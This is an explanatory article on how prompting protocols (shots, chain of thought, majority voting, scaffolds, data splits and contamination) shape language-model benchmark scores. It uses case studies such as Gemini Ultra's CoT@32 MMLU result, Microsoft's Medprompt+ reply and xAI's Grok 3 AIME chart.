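# Comparing language models fairly across zero-shot and few-shot prompting

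## How a model's answer becomes an accuracy score

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or word fragment. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Researchers and companies compare language models mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The model answers every question, software marks each answer right or wrong, and the share of right answers is the model's accuracy. Accuracy depends on how the evaluator ran the test as well as on the model. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave one model the same school arithmetic problems under four kinds of prompt, and its accuracy ranged from 10.4% to 48.7%.

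### The models and the tests

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write a second question, since exam papers list questions one after another. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests, usually in a chat format. A reasoning model is trained to write long reasoning before it answers.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers set during training) and run the model. A closed model is available only through its maker's service, and the maker decides what a tester can see. Some well-known scoring methods need the model's probabilities. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many of these services do not provide them.

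Most of the numbers cited in this field's arguments about prompting come from five benchmarks. Each benchmark is divided into named parts, called splits, and only the test split counts toward the score.

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions and put 14,079 of them in the test split.
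- ARC-Challenge has 2,590 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, 1,172 of them for testing. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept only questions that two simple programs had both got wrong.
- GSM8K has about 8,500 school word problems, 1,000 of them for testing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, describe solutions of two to eight steps, mostly basic arithmetic.
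- MATH has 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave every problem a single final answer that software can check.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the hardest part of a set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), two experts got each of the 198 right while most skilled non-experts got it wrong. On the full set experts reach 65%, and non-experts with web access 34%.

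### One question with options, one without

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reprints an MMLU question about how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer, option A, is that protein transporters called GLUT4 carry it in. The other options involve insulin, an enzyme and a different family of transporters. The dataset stores the question, the four options and the key, the letter A.

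A harness, the software that runs the test, turns this entry into a prompt. In the format that Hendrycks and colleagues devised for MMLU, the prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, then gives the question and its lettered options, and ends with "Answer:". The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the harness takes whichever of A, B, C and D is most probable as the model's choice.

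Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.41, B 0.30, C 0.12 and D 0.05, with the remaining 0.12 spread over tokens that are not options. A is the most probable option and matches the answer key, so the question earns one point. If the model had given B 0.42, the question would have earned nothing. Harnesses usually work with the logarithm of the probability, or log-probability, which is about −0.89 for A. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

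An arithmetic problem without answer options needs another procedure, because the model has to write its own answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The correct answer is 9. A model might write two lines of working and end with "The answer is 9". The harness then applies a rule, called answer extraction, to find the 9 among the other numbers. For prompts that contain worked examples, Kojima and colleagues take whatever follows "The answer is". If the model never wrote those words, they search backwards from the end of the text for something in the right format.

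Accuracy depends only on the extracted number, so a solution that reaches the right number by flawed reasoning still gets full credit. Cobbe and colleagues note that this happens, and Wei and colleagues checked how often. They read 50 solutions with correct answers by LaMDA, a Google model, and found two that were right by coincidence. They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers, which get no credit, and found that 46% were almost correct, with only a slip such as a calculation error.

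A harness can read a model's answer by comparing probabilities or by reading the text the model writes. Either method works for a multiple-choice question, since the harness can also search the model's text for a letter.

The last step is to compute accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. One question therefore changes accuracy by half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond and by less than a hundredth of a point on MMLU. When a test covers many subjects, the evaluator can average over all questions at once, or average within each subject and then across subjects. MMLU's subjects differ greatly in size. In the data that *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) takes from an archived public leaderboard, the largest has 1,534 questions and the median subject has 173. A model that gets 40% on the largest subject and 70% on the median one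 scores 43% averaged over the questions and 55% averaged over the two subjects. According to Biderman and colleagues, the choice shifts results on the whole of MMLU by several percentage points. They give the average over questions as the correct one because the official script computes it.

### Zero-shot, few-shot and chain of thought

The cafeteria problem, slightly shortened, can reach a model in at least four forms.

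| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Answer: The answer is |
| Few-shot, with one worked example | Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now? Answer: The answer is 11. Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Answer: |
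| Few-shot chain of thought | Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. How many does he have now? Answer: Two cans of 3 make 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Answer: |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | Question: A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Answer: Let's think step by step. |

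A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt also contains some solved questions, called worked examples or shots. A prompt with k shots is called k-shot, so the second row is strictly a one-shot prompt. The model's weights don't change in either case.

The zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot conditions described here come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's base model GPT-3. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, or training the model further on thousands of labelled examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. Few-shot prompts contained as many examples as GPT-3 could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. One-shot prompts gave one example and a description of the task, which they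 thought was closest to how people often receive tasks. Zero-shot prompts gave only the description. They called zero-shot "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction what form the answer should take.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompting as different problem settings rather than competing alternatives, and its results for GPT-3 support this. On WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, it scored 78.9%, 78.1% and 79.3%. Moving from zero-shot to few-shot added 27 points on WebQuestions but less than half a point on HellaSwag, so no standard correction can turn a zero-shot score into a few-shot one.

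Examples suited base models well because they showed what kind of answer a test required. The clearest case in Brown and colleagues is LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the passage ends there or that the answer should be a single word, so a base model gives some of its probability to valid words that would continue the sentence. The few-shot prompt shows both by giving several passages that end in a blank, each followed by the missing word. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot and 86.4% few-shot, though some of that gain may come from the blank, which the zero-shot prompt did not use. With one example, GPT-3 scored only 72.5%, so examples can also lower accuracy.

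A model may also fail to respond with one of the letters in a multiple-choice question. Hugging Face gives an example where the most probable next token is "Zygote", when the answer should be A, B, C or D. Including one solved question in the prompt makes such an answer less likely. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as worked examples, and five-shot became the usual way to run the test. The largest GPT-3 model scored about 37.7% on MMLU zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot.

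Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its final answer. Wei and colleagues obtained it by adding the working to each example, as in the third row of the table. In their illustration the plain few-shot prompt leads to the answer 27, and the prompt with working leads to 9. Kojima and colleagues then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could draw out reasoning with no examples at all. Their GSM8K results for text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3, separate the two ingredients:

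| Accuracy on GSM8K | No reasoning requested | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 30 points or more in both rows. Adding eight examples raised it by 5 points without reasoning and 8 with it. The model dates from 2022, so these gains may not be typical of current models. The labels "zero-shot" and "few-shot" don't indicate whether the prompt asked for reasoning, which mattered most here.

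"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, and a reasoning model may still write pages of working before it answers a zero-shot question. A comparison that reports only the number of shots may therefore pair a model that reasoned with one that answered directly. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) deals with this by running ARC-Challenge both with direct answers and with reasoning.

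### The protocol

A protocol is everything besides the model that determines a score: the questions, the prompt, the worked examples, the settings, how answers are read and how results are averaged. For the 48.7% above, the protocol includes the GSM8K questions, eight examples with worked solutions from Wei and colleagues, and always picking the most probable next token. It also includes searching for "The answer is" and running the test once with a fixed seed, as Kojima and colleagues did. Changing any of these may change the score. The choice of harness, the program that runs the test, can also change it. Hugging Face ran MMLU with three harnesses and got different scores for the same model.

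A score therefore belongs to a model and a protocol together. Write S(A, P) for the score of model A under protocol P, and suppose that someone has tested A under P and a second model, B, under another protocol, Q. The gap between the two published numbers splits into two parts:

S(A, P) − S(B, Q) = [S(A, P) − S(B, P)] + [S(B, P) − S(B, Q)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models under one protocol, which is what most readers want to know. The second is the effect on B of changing the protocol. Two published scores give only the sum, and separating the parts requires running B again under P. Outsiders cannot do that for a model that its maker has never released, such as Google's PaLM.

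It is also unsafe to take the second bracket from another model, because a change in prompt can affect models differently. On LAMBADA, Brown and colleagues made the same change from a zero-shot prompt to few-shot fill-in-the-blank examples for GPT-3 models of every size. The largest gained about 10 points, and the smallest lost almost 20.

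## Deciding what is to be compared

An evaluator has to decide early whether to treat every model the same way, because the same change of prompt can raise one model's score and lower another's. The evaluator can test all the models under a common protocol, or look for the protocol that gives each model its highest score and compare those scores. The two designs measure different things, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

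### One protocol for all, or each model's best

An evaluator who uses a common protocol P compares S(A, P) with S(B, P) and learns how the models perform under identical treatment. A company needs this comparison if it has a working prompt and is thinking of replacing the model behind it.

The choice of protocol P is the weak point. An evaluator who has seen the results under several protocols can publish only the results from one where a favoured model wins, and still truthfully say that every model got the same prompt.

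The other design compares the highest score that A reaches under any of a set of protocols with the highest that B reaches. It shows how well each model can do when prompted skilfully, which matters to someone who will spend weeks adapting a prompt to one model. It also keeps a model from scoring low only because of an awkward prompt. But it favours the model the tester worked on hardest, which in a company's announcement is likely to be the company's own.

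Picking the best of several scores also inflates the result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% under each of five prompts, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The best of the five scores will then average about 73.5%. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points to this kind of selection in the published scores of Google's medical models, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Google's researchers had run several prompting approaches and kept the best one for each dataset. Some evaluators allow a narrower choice, such as the better of two question formats. According to *The table was honest*, by Onyx Digital Intelligence, a 2026 release table from the AI company xAI lists each rival's best available score.

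Many published tables follow neither design. *Gemini* (2023), the Gemini Team's technical report on Google's models, lists GSM8K scores for nine models under five methods. Two of Google's models were scored by majority vote over 32 solutions. GPT-4's score came from a version that had extra training and was given five worked examples with reasoning. Claude 2 was given no examples, and the rest were given five or eight. These scores don't show how the models do under equal treatment or how well each can do at its best.

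### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 in December 2023

In December 2023, Google reported that its new model, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.04% on MMLU. The best earlier result was 86.4%, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 with five worked examples. The benchmark's estimate for human experts was 89.8%, so Google presented Ultra as the first model to reach expert level.

Ultra reached 90.04% with a method that Google labels CoT@32. For each question it works as follows:

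1. The model writes 32 separate solutions, each with its reasoning and a final letter. The program picks tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. The harness counts how many solutions end in each letter.
3. If the most common letter has a large enough share of the 32, that letter is the answer.
4. If not, the harness ignores the vote and takes the letter that the model finds most probable without any reasoning. This is the greedy answer.

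Suppose the required share is 60%. If 22 of the 32 solutions end in B, B has 69% and becomes the answer. If 12 end in A, 10 in C, 6 in B and 4 in D, no letter reaches 60%, so the greedy answer is used, even if it is C. The idea is that when a model's solutions contradict one another, its reasoning may be making its answers worse. Google set the required share separately for each model, using MMLU's validation split.

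The method takes a lot of computation. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, the model has to write about 450,000 solutions, whereas the usual five-shot test needs only one letter per question.

Google also ran GPT-4 with CoT@32, and the *Gemini* report gives enough figures to compare the two models in four ways.

| How the model answered MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
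| Five worked examples | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |
| Plain majority of 32 solutions | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 |
| CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |

The advertised lead was 3.64 points, from 90.04% against GPT-4's 86.4%. Of this, 2.75 points are the difference between the models under CoT@32, and the other 0.89 come from testing GPT-4 with a different method. Removing those 0.89 points doesn't settle which model is better, because GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points when both models are tested with five worked examples.

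The table also shows that voting over 32 solutions raised Ultra's score by only one point over its greedy answers, while the fallback to the greedy answer added another five. GPT-4 gained about three points from the vote and nothing further from the fallback. Ultra's lead therefore depends on the fallback, a rule that Google itself proposed.

Google also tuned the threshold for GPT-4 and printed both models' five-shot scores in the report. The launch publicity was less balanced. The news site The Decoder noted that Google kept the five-shot comparison off "the big stage", and a week later called the launch messaging "somewhat misleading" in *Microsoft puts GPT-4 ahead of Gemini Ultra again, using Google's own tricks*. The figures support the narrower claim that Ultra scores above 90% when allowed to write 32 solutions per question and fall back on a direct answer.

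### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, responded within about a week with *Steering at the Frontier*, which reported a GPT-4 score of 90.10% on MMLU, ahead of Ultra by 0.06 points, or about eight questions. Microsoft used Medprompt+, an extension of the Medprompt method that Nori and colleagues had developed for medical exam questions.

Medprompt starts with a set of training questions whose answers are known. GPT-4 writes a reasoned solution to each, and the program discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer. For each test question, the program finds the five training questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt as worked examples, with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and the program takes the most frequent answer as final. Shuffling the options counters a model's tendency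 to choose options in certain positions.

Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting* shows how much each prompting technique added to the score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Accuracy on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 81.7% |
| Randomly chosen worked examples | 83.9% |
| The same, with reasoning | 87.3% |
| Similar worked examples, with reasoning | 88.4% |
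| The same, with a vote over shuffled options | 90.2% |

GPT-4 gained 8.5 points in total, with no change to its weights. Nori and colleagues warn that the components interact, so adding them in a different order would have split the gain among them differently.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU using five calls to the model per question and 89.56% using 20. Microsoft raised this to 90.10% by adding a second, simpler prompt and a procedure for combining the answers from both. That procedure relies partly on GPT-4's confidence in each candidate answer, which comes from log-probabilities. OpenAI's service didn't give the public access to these at the time, so outsiders could not yet reproduce the top score, even with the scripts Microsoft published. Microsoft acknowledged this and expected the restriction to end soon.

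A tester who knows the score to beat can keep adding calls and prompts until the model beats it. The sequence of 89.1%, 89.56% and 90.10% fits that pattern, though it doesn't prove that Microsoft worked this way. Microsoft's comparison also didn't include a run of Gemini Ultra with Medprompt+. Both companies had shown that their model could reach about 90% with a method fitted to it, but a 0.06-point gap between scores from two different methods isn't useful evidence about the models.

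Microsoft also compared the two models on other benchmarks, mostly with simple prompts for GPT-4, and there the mismatch is larger. On MATH, it compared GPT-4's 68.42% without examples to Google's 53.2% for Ultra with four examples. But Google had also tested GPT-4 with four examples and got 52.9%, only 0.3 points behind Ultra. The 15-point lead Microsoft found for GPT-4 therefore comes entirely from the difference between its own GPT-4 result and Google's. The prompt may explain that difference, or the two companies may have used different versions of GPT-4.

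### Equal effort, equal samples, equal reasoning

The Gemini and GPT-4 scores differ in how much work the testers and the models put in. A fair comparison keeps three things equal, or states them beside the scores:

- the effort that went into tuning the prompt and the voting rule;
- the number of solutions the model writes for each question;
- the length of the reasoning in each solution.

*Tuning effort* is the hardest of these to measure. Microsoft reported that its whole exercise took "just a couple of days", which is more than most announcements disclose. An evaluator can at least give every model the same list of methods to try and the same number of trials. The evaluator can also hold back some questions until the tuning is over, as Nori and colleagues did with a fifth of each dataset.

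*The number of solutions* per problem can change a score by more than the usual gap between rival models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results for o1, an early reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. With one solution per problem, o1 averaged 74%. It scored 83% by majority vote over 64 solutions and 93% when a separately trained scoring program chose from 1,000. Developers label a single-solution score pass@1 and a 64-solution vote cons@64, short for consensus.

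Voting helps some models more than others, so it can also change a ranking. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77.3% with one solution, and its preview version, o1-preview, scored 73.3%. With voting over 64 solutions, o1 rose only to 78.0%, while o1-preview rose to 78.3%. An evaluator who uses voting should therefore use it for every model and also publish the single-solution scores.

Taking more samples also brings diminishing returns. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes experiments in which systems made many attempts at each problem. Between scores of roughly 20% and 80% on a benchmark, each additional percentage point multiplied the cost by about the same factor. A plot of score against cost is therefore more useful than a single score, because it lets readers compare two models at the same cost.

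*Reasoning length* matters even when every model writes one solution. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy improved as the model spent more time reasoning, and it tested o1 at the highest reasoning setting unless it said otherwise. With one solution per question, o1 scored 90.8% on MMLU, slightly above the score Gemini Ultra had reached nine months earlier only with CoT@32. The number of samples is therefore a poor measure of how much computation a reasoning model uses. Counting all the tokens a model writes, or their price, accounts for both the number of solutions and their length.

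### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, people argued publicly about the number of solutions. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a cons@64 score of 93.3% for its new model on the 2025 AIME and labelled it as such, but the launch chart was harder to read correctly. According to *Which is the best AI?*, from the business school Esade, xAI's bars had a dark part for the first answer and a lighter part for the vote over 64 answers, while the competitors' bars had no lighter part.

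Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee then objected to the comparison. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had scored 86.6% with single attempts, so its score was not comparable with one from a vote over 64 attempts.

| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
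| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |

Grok 3 appeared to lead o3-mini by 6.7 points, but it trailed by 9.3 when each model had one attempt. The vote also reversed the order of xAI's two models.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had only copied OpenAI's practice. OpenAI had used shaded bars for 64-solution votes in 2024, but it gave vote results for both o1 and GPT-4o, the older model in the comparison. Data Phoenix points to another OpenAI comparison, in which o3-mini with one attempt beat the older o1 with 64. The conditions were unequal there too, but the advantage went to the model that lost, whereas in the Grok 3 chart it went to the model being promoted. OpenAI's conclusion therefore still holds. Medprompt's result on MedQA holds for the same reason. It reached 90.2% with five calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%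 with a method that could use as many as 44.

Some of xAI's claims did not depend on the vote. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini (high) on three other tests: the 2024 AIME, GPQA and the coding test LiveCodeBench. The dispute was about one exam, and single-attempt scores for every model would have settled it. Outside testers can supply such scores. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* relied on independent runs and put xAI's next model, Grok 4, at 88% on a set of mathematics competitions, against 85% for the previous best.

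### Comparing agents

The choice between a common protocol and each model's best protocol matters even more for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. The software that runs an agent, called its scaffold, supplies the prompts and settings and determines which tools the model can use.

Epoch AI, an independent benchmarking group, found that prompts now make little difference to reasoning models on simple question sets, but that scaffolds still matter a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, switching the scaffold changed the result by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking.

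Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold, such as the simple mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models. It says evaluators need to test leading products, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to measure how far the best AI systems have come. A product's score reflects both the model and its scaffold, so it can't show which model is better. But a basic scaffold may understate what people can already do with a model.

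Epoch AI warns that tailoring a scaffold to each model makes the models hard to compare directly and encourages testers to keep adjusting the scaffold until the benchmark score goes up. Using a standard scaffold also affects the comparison. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so the gap between a strong model and a weak one depends partly on which scaffold the evaluator picks.

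### Matching the design to the purpose

| Purpose | Design | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model behind an existing prompt | Common protocol, using that prompt | Everything except the model |
| Rank models for general use | Common protocol, fixed before anyone sees results, with a second protocol as a check | Questions, prompt, number of solutions, reasoning budget and answer reading |
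| Find out what each model can do in skilled hands | Each model's best | Methods allowed, tuning effort, and tokens or cost per question |
| Compare models as agents | One standard scaffold | Tools, prompts, and limits on steps and cost |
| Measure how far the best systems have come | Best available product for each model | Tasks and scoring; state the product, its tools and its cost |

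## Choosing the test questions

Evaluators should test every model in a comparison on the same questions, whether they use one protocol for all the models or look for the best protocol for each. A shared benchmark name doesn't guarantee this. Evaluators use different parts of a dataset, leave out questions that won't run, and average the results in different ways. Some models' training data also included the questions.

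### Training, validation and test splits

Most benchmarks have three splits. Developers use the training split to train a model or as a source of worked examples. They use the validation split to choose between versions of a model, a prompt or a setting. The test split is for measuring the version they chose, and it should play no part in the choice. Picking the best of several prompts inflates that prompt's score on the questions used to pick it, so developers need fresh questions to measure how good it is.

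Many published scores come from validation questions. Some dataset makers keep the test answers secret, which stops people from tuning on them but also stops outsiders from scoring a model themselves, so outsiders use the validation split, whose answers are public. But a developer may already have used those questions to choose a prompt or a version of the model.

An open evaluation standard called OLMES settles which split to use. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, apply two rules to ten multiple-choice benchmarks:

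- Use the test split if its answers are public, and otherwise the validation split.
- If there are more than 1,500 questions, draw 1,000 of them at random.

| Benchmark | Subject | Split | Questions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | Test | all 1,172 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | Test | 1,000 of 2,376 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | Validation | 1,000 of 3,270 |
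| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | Validation | all 1,221 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the best continuation | Validation | 1,000 of 10,042 |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | Test | all 14,042 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | Test | all 500 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | Validation | 1,000 of 1,838 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | Validation | 1,000 of 1,954 |
| WinoGrande | Filling in a blank | Validation | all 1,267 |

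Six of the ten scores come from validation questions. MMLU is an exception to the sampling rule because a sample of 1,000 questions would leave fewer than 18 per subject on average.

Gu and colleagues draw each sample with a fixed random seed, so everyone who follows the standard gets the same 1,000 questions. They argue that more questions would add little, because factors such as prompt format move scores more than the sampling does. This argument is reasonable when the models' scores are far apart. But on ARC-Easy and PIQA the standard error, a measure of how far chance moves a score, was 0.8 to 1.5 points, so a one-point gap between two models could easily be chance.

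### One name, several tests

"MATH" can refer to at least three tests. The first is the original test split of 5,000 problems. The second, MATH-500, is a random sample of 500 problems from that split. It comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which moved the other 4,500 into its training set to reduce the risk of overfitting to the 7,500 original training problems. The third, Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*, consists of the 1,324 test problems with the highest difficulty rating, chosen because leading models were not yet close to solving all of them.

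MATH-500 is a random sample of the full test set with about the same mix of subjects and difficulty, so the two should give similar scores. Scores on the Level 5 problems alone are lower. For example, a model that solves 70% of the Level 5 problems and 95% of the easier ones scores 88% on the full test set. If a model was trained on the 4,500 test problems moved into the training set, it has seen nine tenths of the original test set, and only its score on the other 500 is meaningful.

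*Evaluate reward models on multi choice benchmarks*, a page of research notes, lists three versions of GPQA: an extended set of 546 questions, a main set of 448 and Diamond, which has 198. The human baseline depends on the set. In the paper that introduced GPQA, experts score about 65% on the extended set, 72% on the main set and 81% on Diamond. A model that scores 75% on Diamond is therefore below the experts' level on those questions, even though its score is higher than their 65% on the extended set.

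Sometimes testers leave out questions for technical reasons. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, and each needs a working copy of an old code base. When OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it reported results on 477 of the tasks, the ones that it had validated on its own systems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists other counts:

| Tester and model | Tasks used |
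|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 477 |
| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 489 |
| Anthropic, later models | 500 |

Epoch AI expects its 16 omissions to have a negligible effect, and the effect of OpenAI's 23 can be bounded. Suppose a model solves 334 of 477 tasks, or 70%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. The true figure is probably near the middle of that range, but a one-point lead over a model that ran all 500 tasks is unreliable. The same problem arises when a tester runs a closed model on only part of a benchmark to save money.

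### Averaging over questions or over subjects

On MMLU, which of two models scores higher can depend on whether the average is taken over questions or over subjects. The largest subject has 1,534 of the 14,042 questions, so it counts for 10.9% of an average over questions but 1.8% of an average over subjects.

In a hypothetical example, model X scores 50% on the largest subject and 75% on each of the other 56, while model Y scores 73% on every subject.

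| | Average over questions | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Model Y | 73.0% | 73.0% |

For X, the first average is (767 + 9,381) right answers divided by 14,042, and the second is (50 + 56 × 75) divided by 57. Y scores 0.7 points higher than X on the first average and 1.6 points lower on the second.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of average matters for real models. Biderman and colleagues put the effect at several percentage points and favour averaging across questions. Gu and colleagues prefer averaging across subjects because it better reflects the range of fields, but they computed both averages for 15 base models and found little difference. In the usual format with lettered options, the largest gap was 1.6 points, for the open-weight model OLMo-7B-0424, and most gaps were below one point.

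Gu and colleagues' measurements are the better evidence, since Biderman and colleagues give no figures for their claim. But the 15 models are all base models from 2024 or earlier, and a model with a marked weakness in one large subject, like X, would show a bigger gap. Small gaps can also matter when two models are close. For example, Llama 2 13B led OLMo-7B-0424 by 1.4 points when scores were averaged over subjects and by 2.7 when they were averaged over questions.

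In the lettered format, the average over subjects was always at least as high as the average over questions. Comparing one model's average over subjects with another's average over questions therefore tends to favour the first model. Using the same average for both models removes that bias.

### Labelled questions used for tuning

Someone who writes a few-shot prompt with five worked examples may have used hundreds more labelled questions to decide on its wording. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) examined how well few-shot prompting works when the prompt writer has no labelled questions beyond the worked examples, a condition they named true few-shot learning.

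Their main experiment used LAMA, a test of factual recall that covers 41 types of fact, such as where people were born. For each type they had about 12 differently worded prompts. They tested nine models, from one with 82 million weights to the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion, and compared three ways of picking the wording:

- at random;
- with the five examples alone;
- by accuracy on many further labelled questions, as earlier researchers had done.

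One method for choosing a prompt's wording with five examples was cross-validation. For each wording, the program shows the model four examples and records the probability the model gives the right answer to the fifth. It repeats this until it has left out each example once, then keeps the wording with the best average. Perez and colleagues also tried a method in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

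Wordings picked from five examples scored 5 to 7 points lower on average than wordings picked with the extra questions. They outperformed random wordings by only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Raising the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve results in the smaller models.

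Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its accuracy on the test questions, so part of the gap is probably luck. But the effect was large enough that a model whose wording was chosen using the extra questions often beat a larger model whose wording was chosen using five examples.

A second experiment changed a published ranking. ADAPET, a method that trains a model's weights on 32 examples, averaged 77.3% on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Two earlier methods, iPET and PET, had reached 76.8% and 74.1%. ADAPET's developers had chosen its settings with validation questions. Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings from the 32 examples instead, and the average fell to about 73%, below both older methods. This doesn't prove that the older methods are better, because Perez and colleagues suspect that iPET's and PET's developers also relied on validation results.

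Zero-shot scores can depend on labelled data in the same way. Perez and colleagues found that OpenAI had tuned the prompts for CLIP, an image-recognition model, on the 1.28 million labelled training images in the ImageNet benchmark. Prompt tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 5 points, and the result still counted as zero-shot.

These models are old. Epoch AI found that wording now has little effect on reasoning models' scores on simple question sets, which suggests that the gap has shrunk. The argument also applies to other choices a tester can tune, such as a voting threshold or an agent's scaffold, which can still change scores a lot.

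### Keeping the choice of prompt off the test questions

An evaluator can keep tuning and testing apart in three steps:

1. List the candidate prompts and the rule for choosing among them, with the same number of candidates for every model.
2. Choose on questions that will not count toward the score. If the score will come from the validation split, as it does for HellaSwag under OLMES, take the tuning questions from the training split.
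3. Fix the whole protocol and run the test once.

Perez and colleagues recommend reporting every prompt considered, the rule for choosing among them, and the number of test runs. They also count every labelled question that influenced a decision as data the method used. A prompt copied from another paper needs the same care, because its writers may have tuned it on the benchmark the evaluator plans to run.

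Competition exams have no validation and test splits, but different years can serve the same purpose. *Heimdall* (2025) trains a model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct, selects the version that did best on AIME 2024, and uses AIME 2025 as the test. Because the 2024 result was used for tuning, only the 2025 result can be fairly compared with another model's.

The amount of labelled data that can fairly be used to tune prompts depends on who will use the results. A company with 1,000 labelled questions of its own can tune prompts on most of them and test on the rest, and the scores will reflect the data it has. But a few-shot score from a prompt tuned on 1,000 questions is misleading for someone who has only five.

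### Test questions in the training data

Careful tuning doesn't help if the test questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Most training data comes from the web, where public benchmarks and their answers circulate. Testers can also expose questions by sending them to a closed model's maker.

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, measured the effect by comparing models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. Because the older exam might have been easier, they used the change in scores between human contestants of the same rank in the two years to estimate the change expected from difficulty alone. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher.

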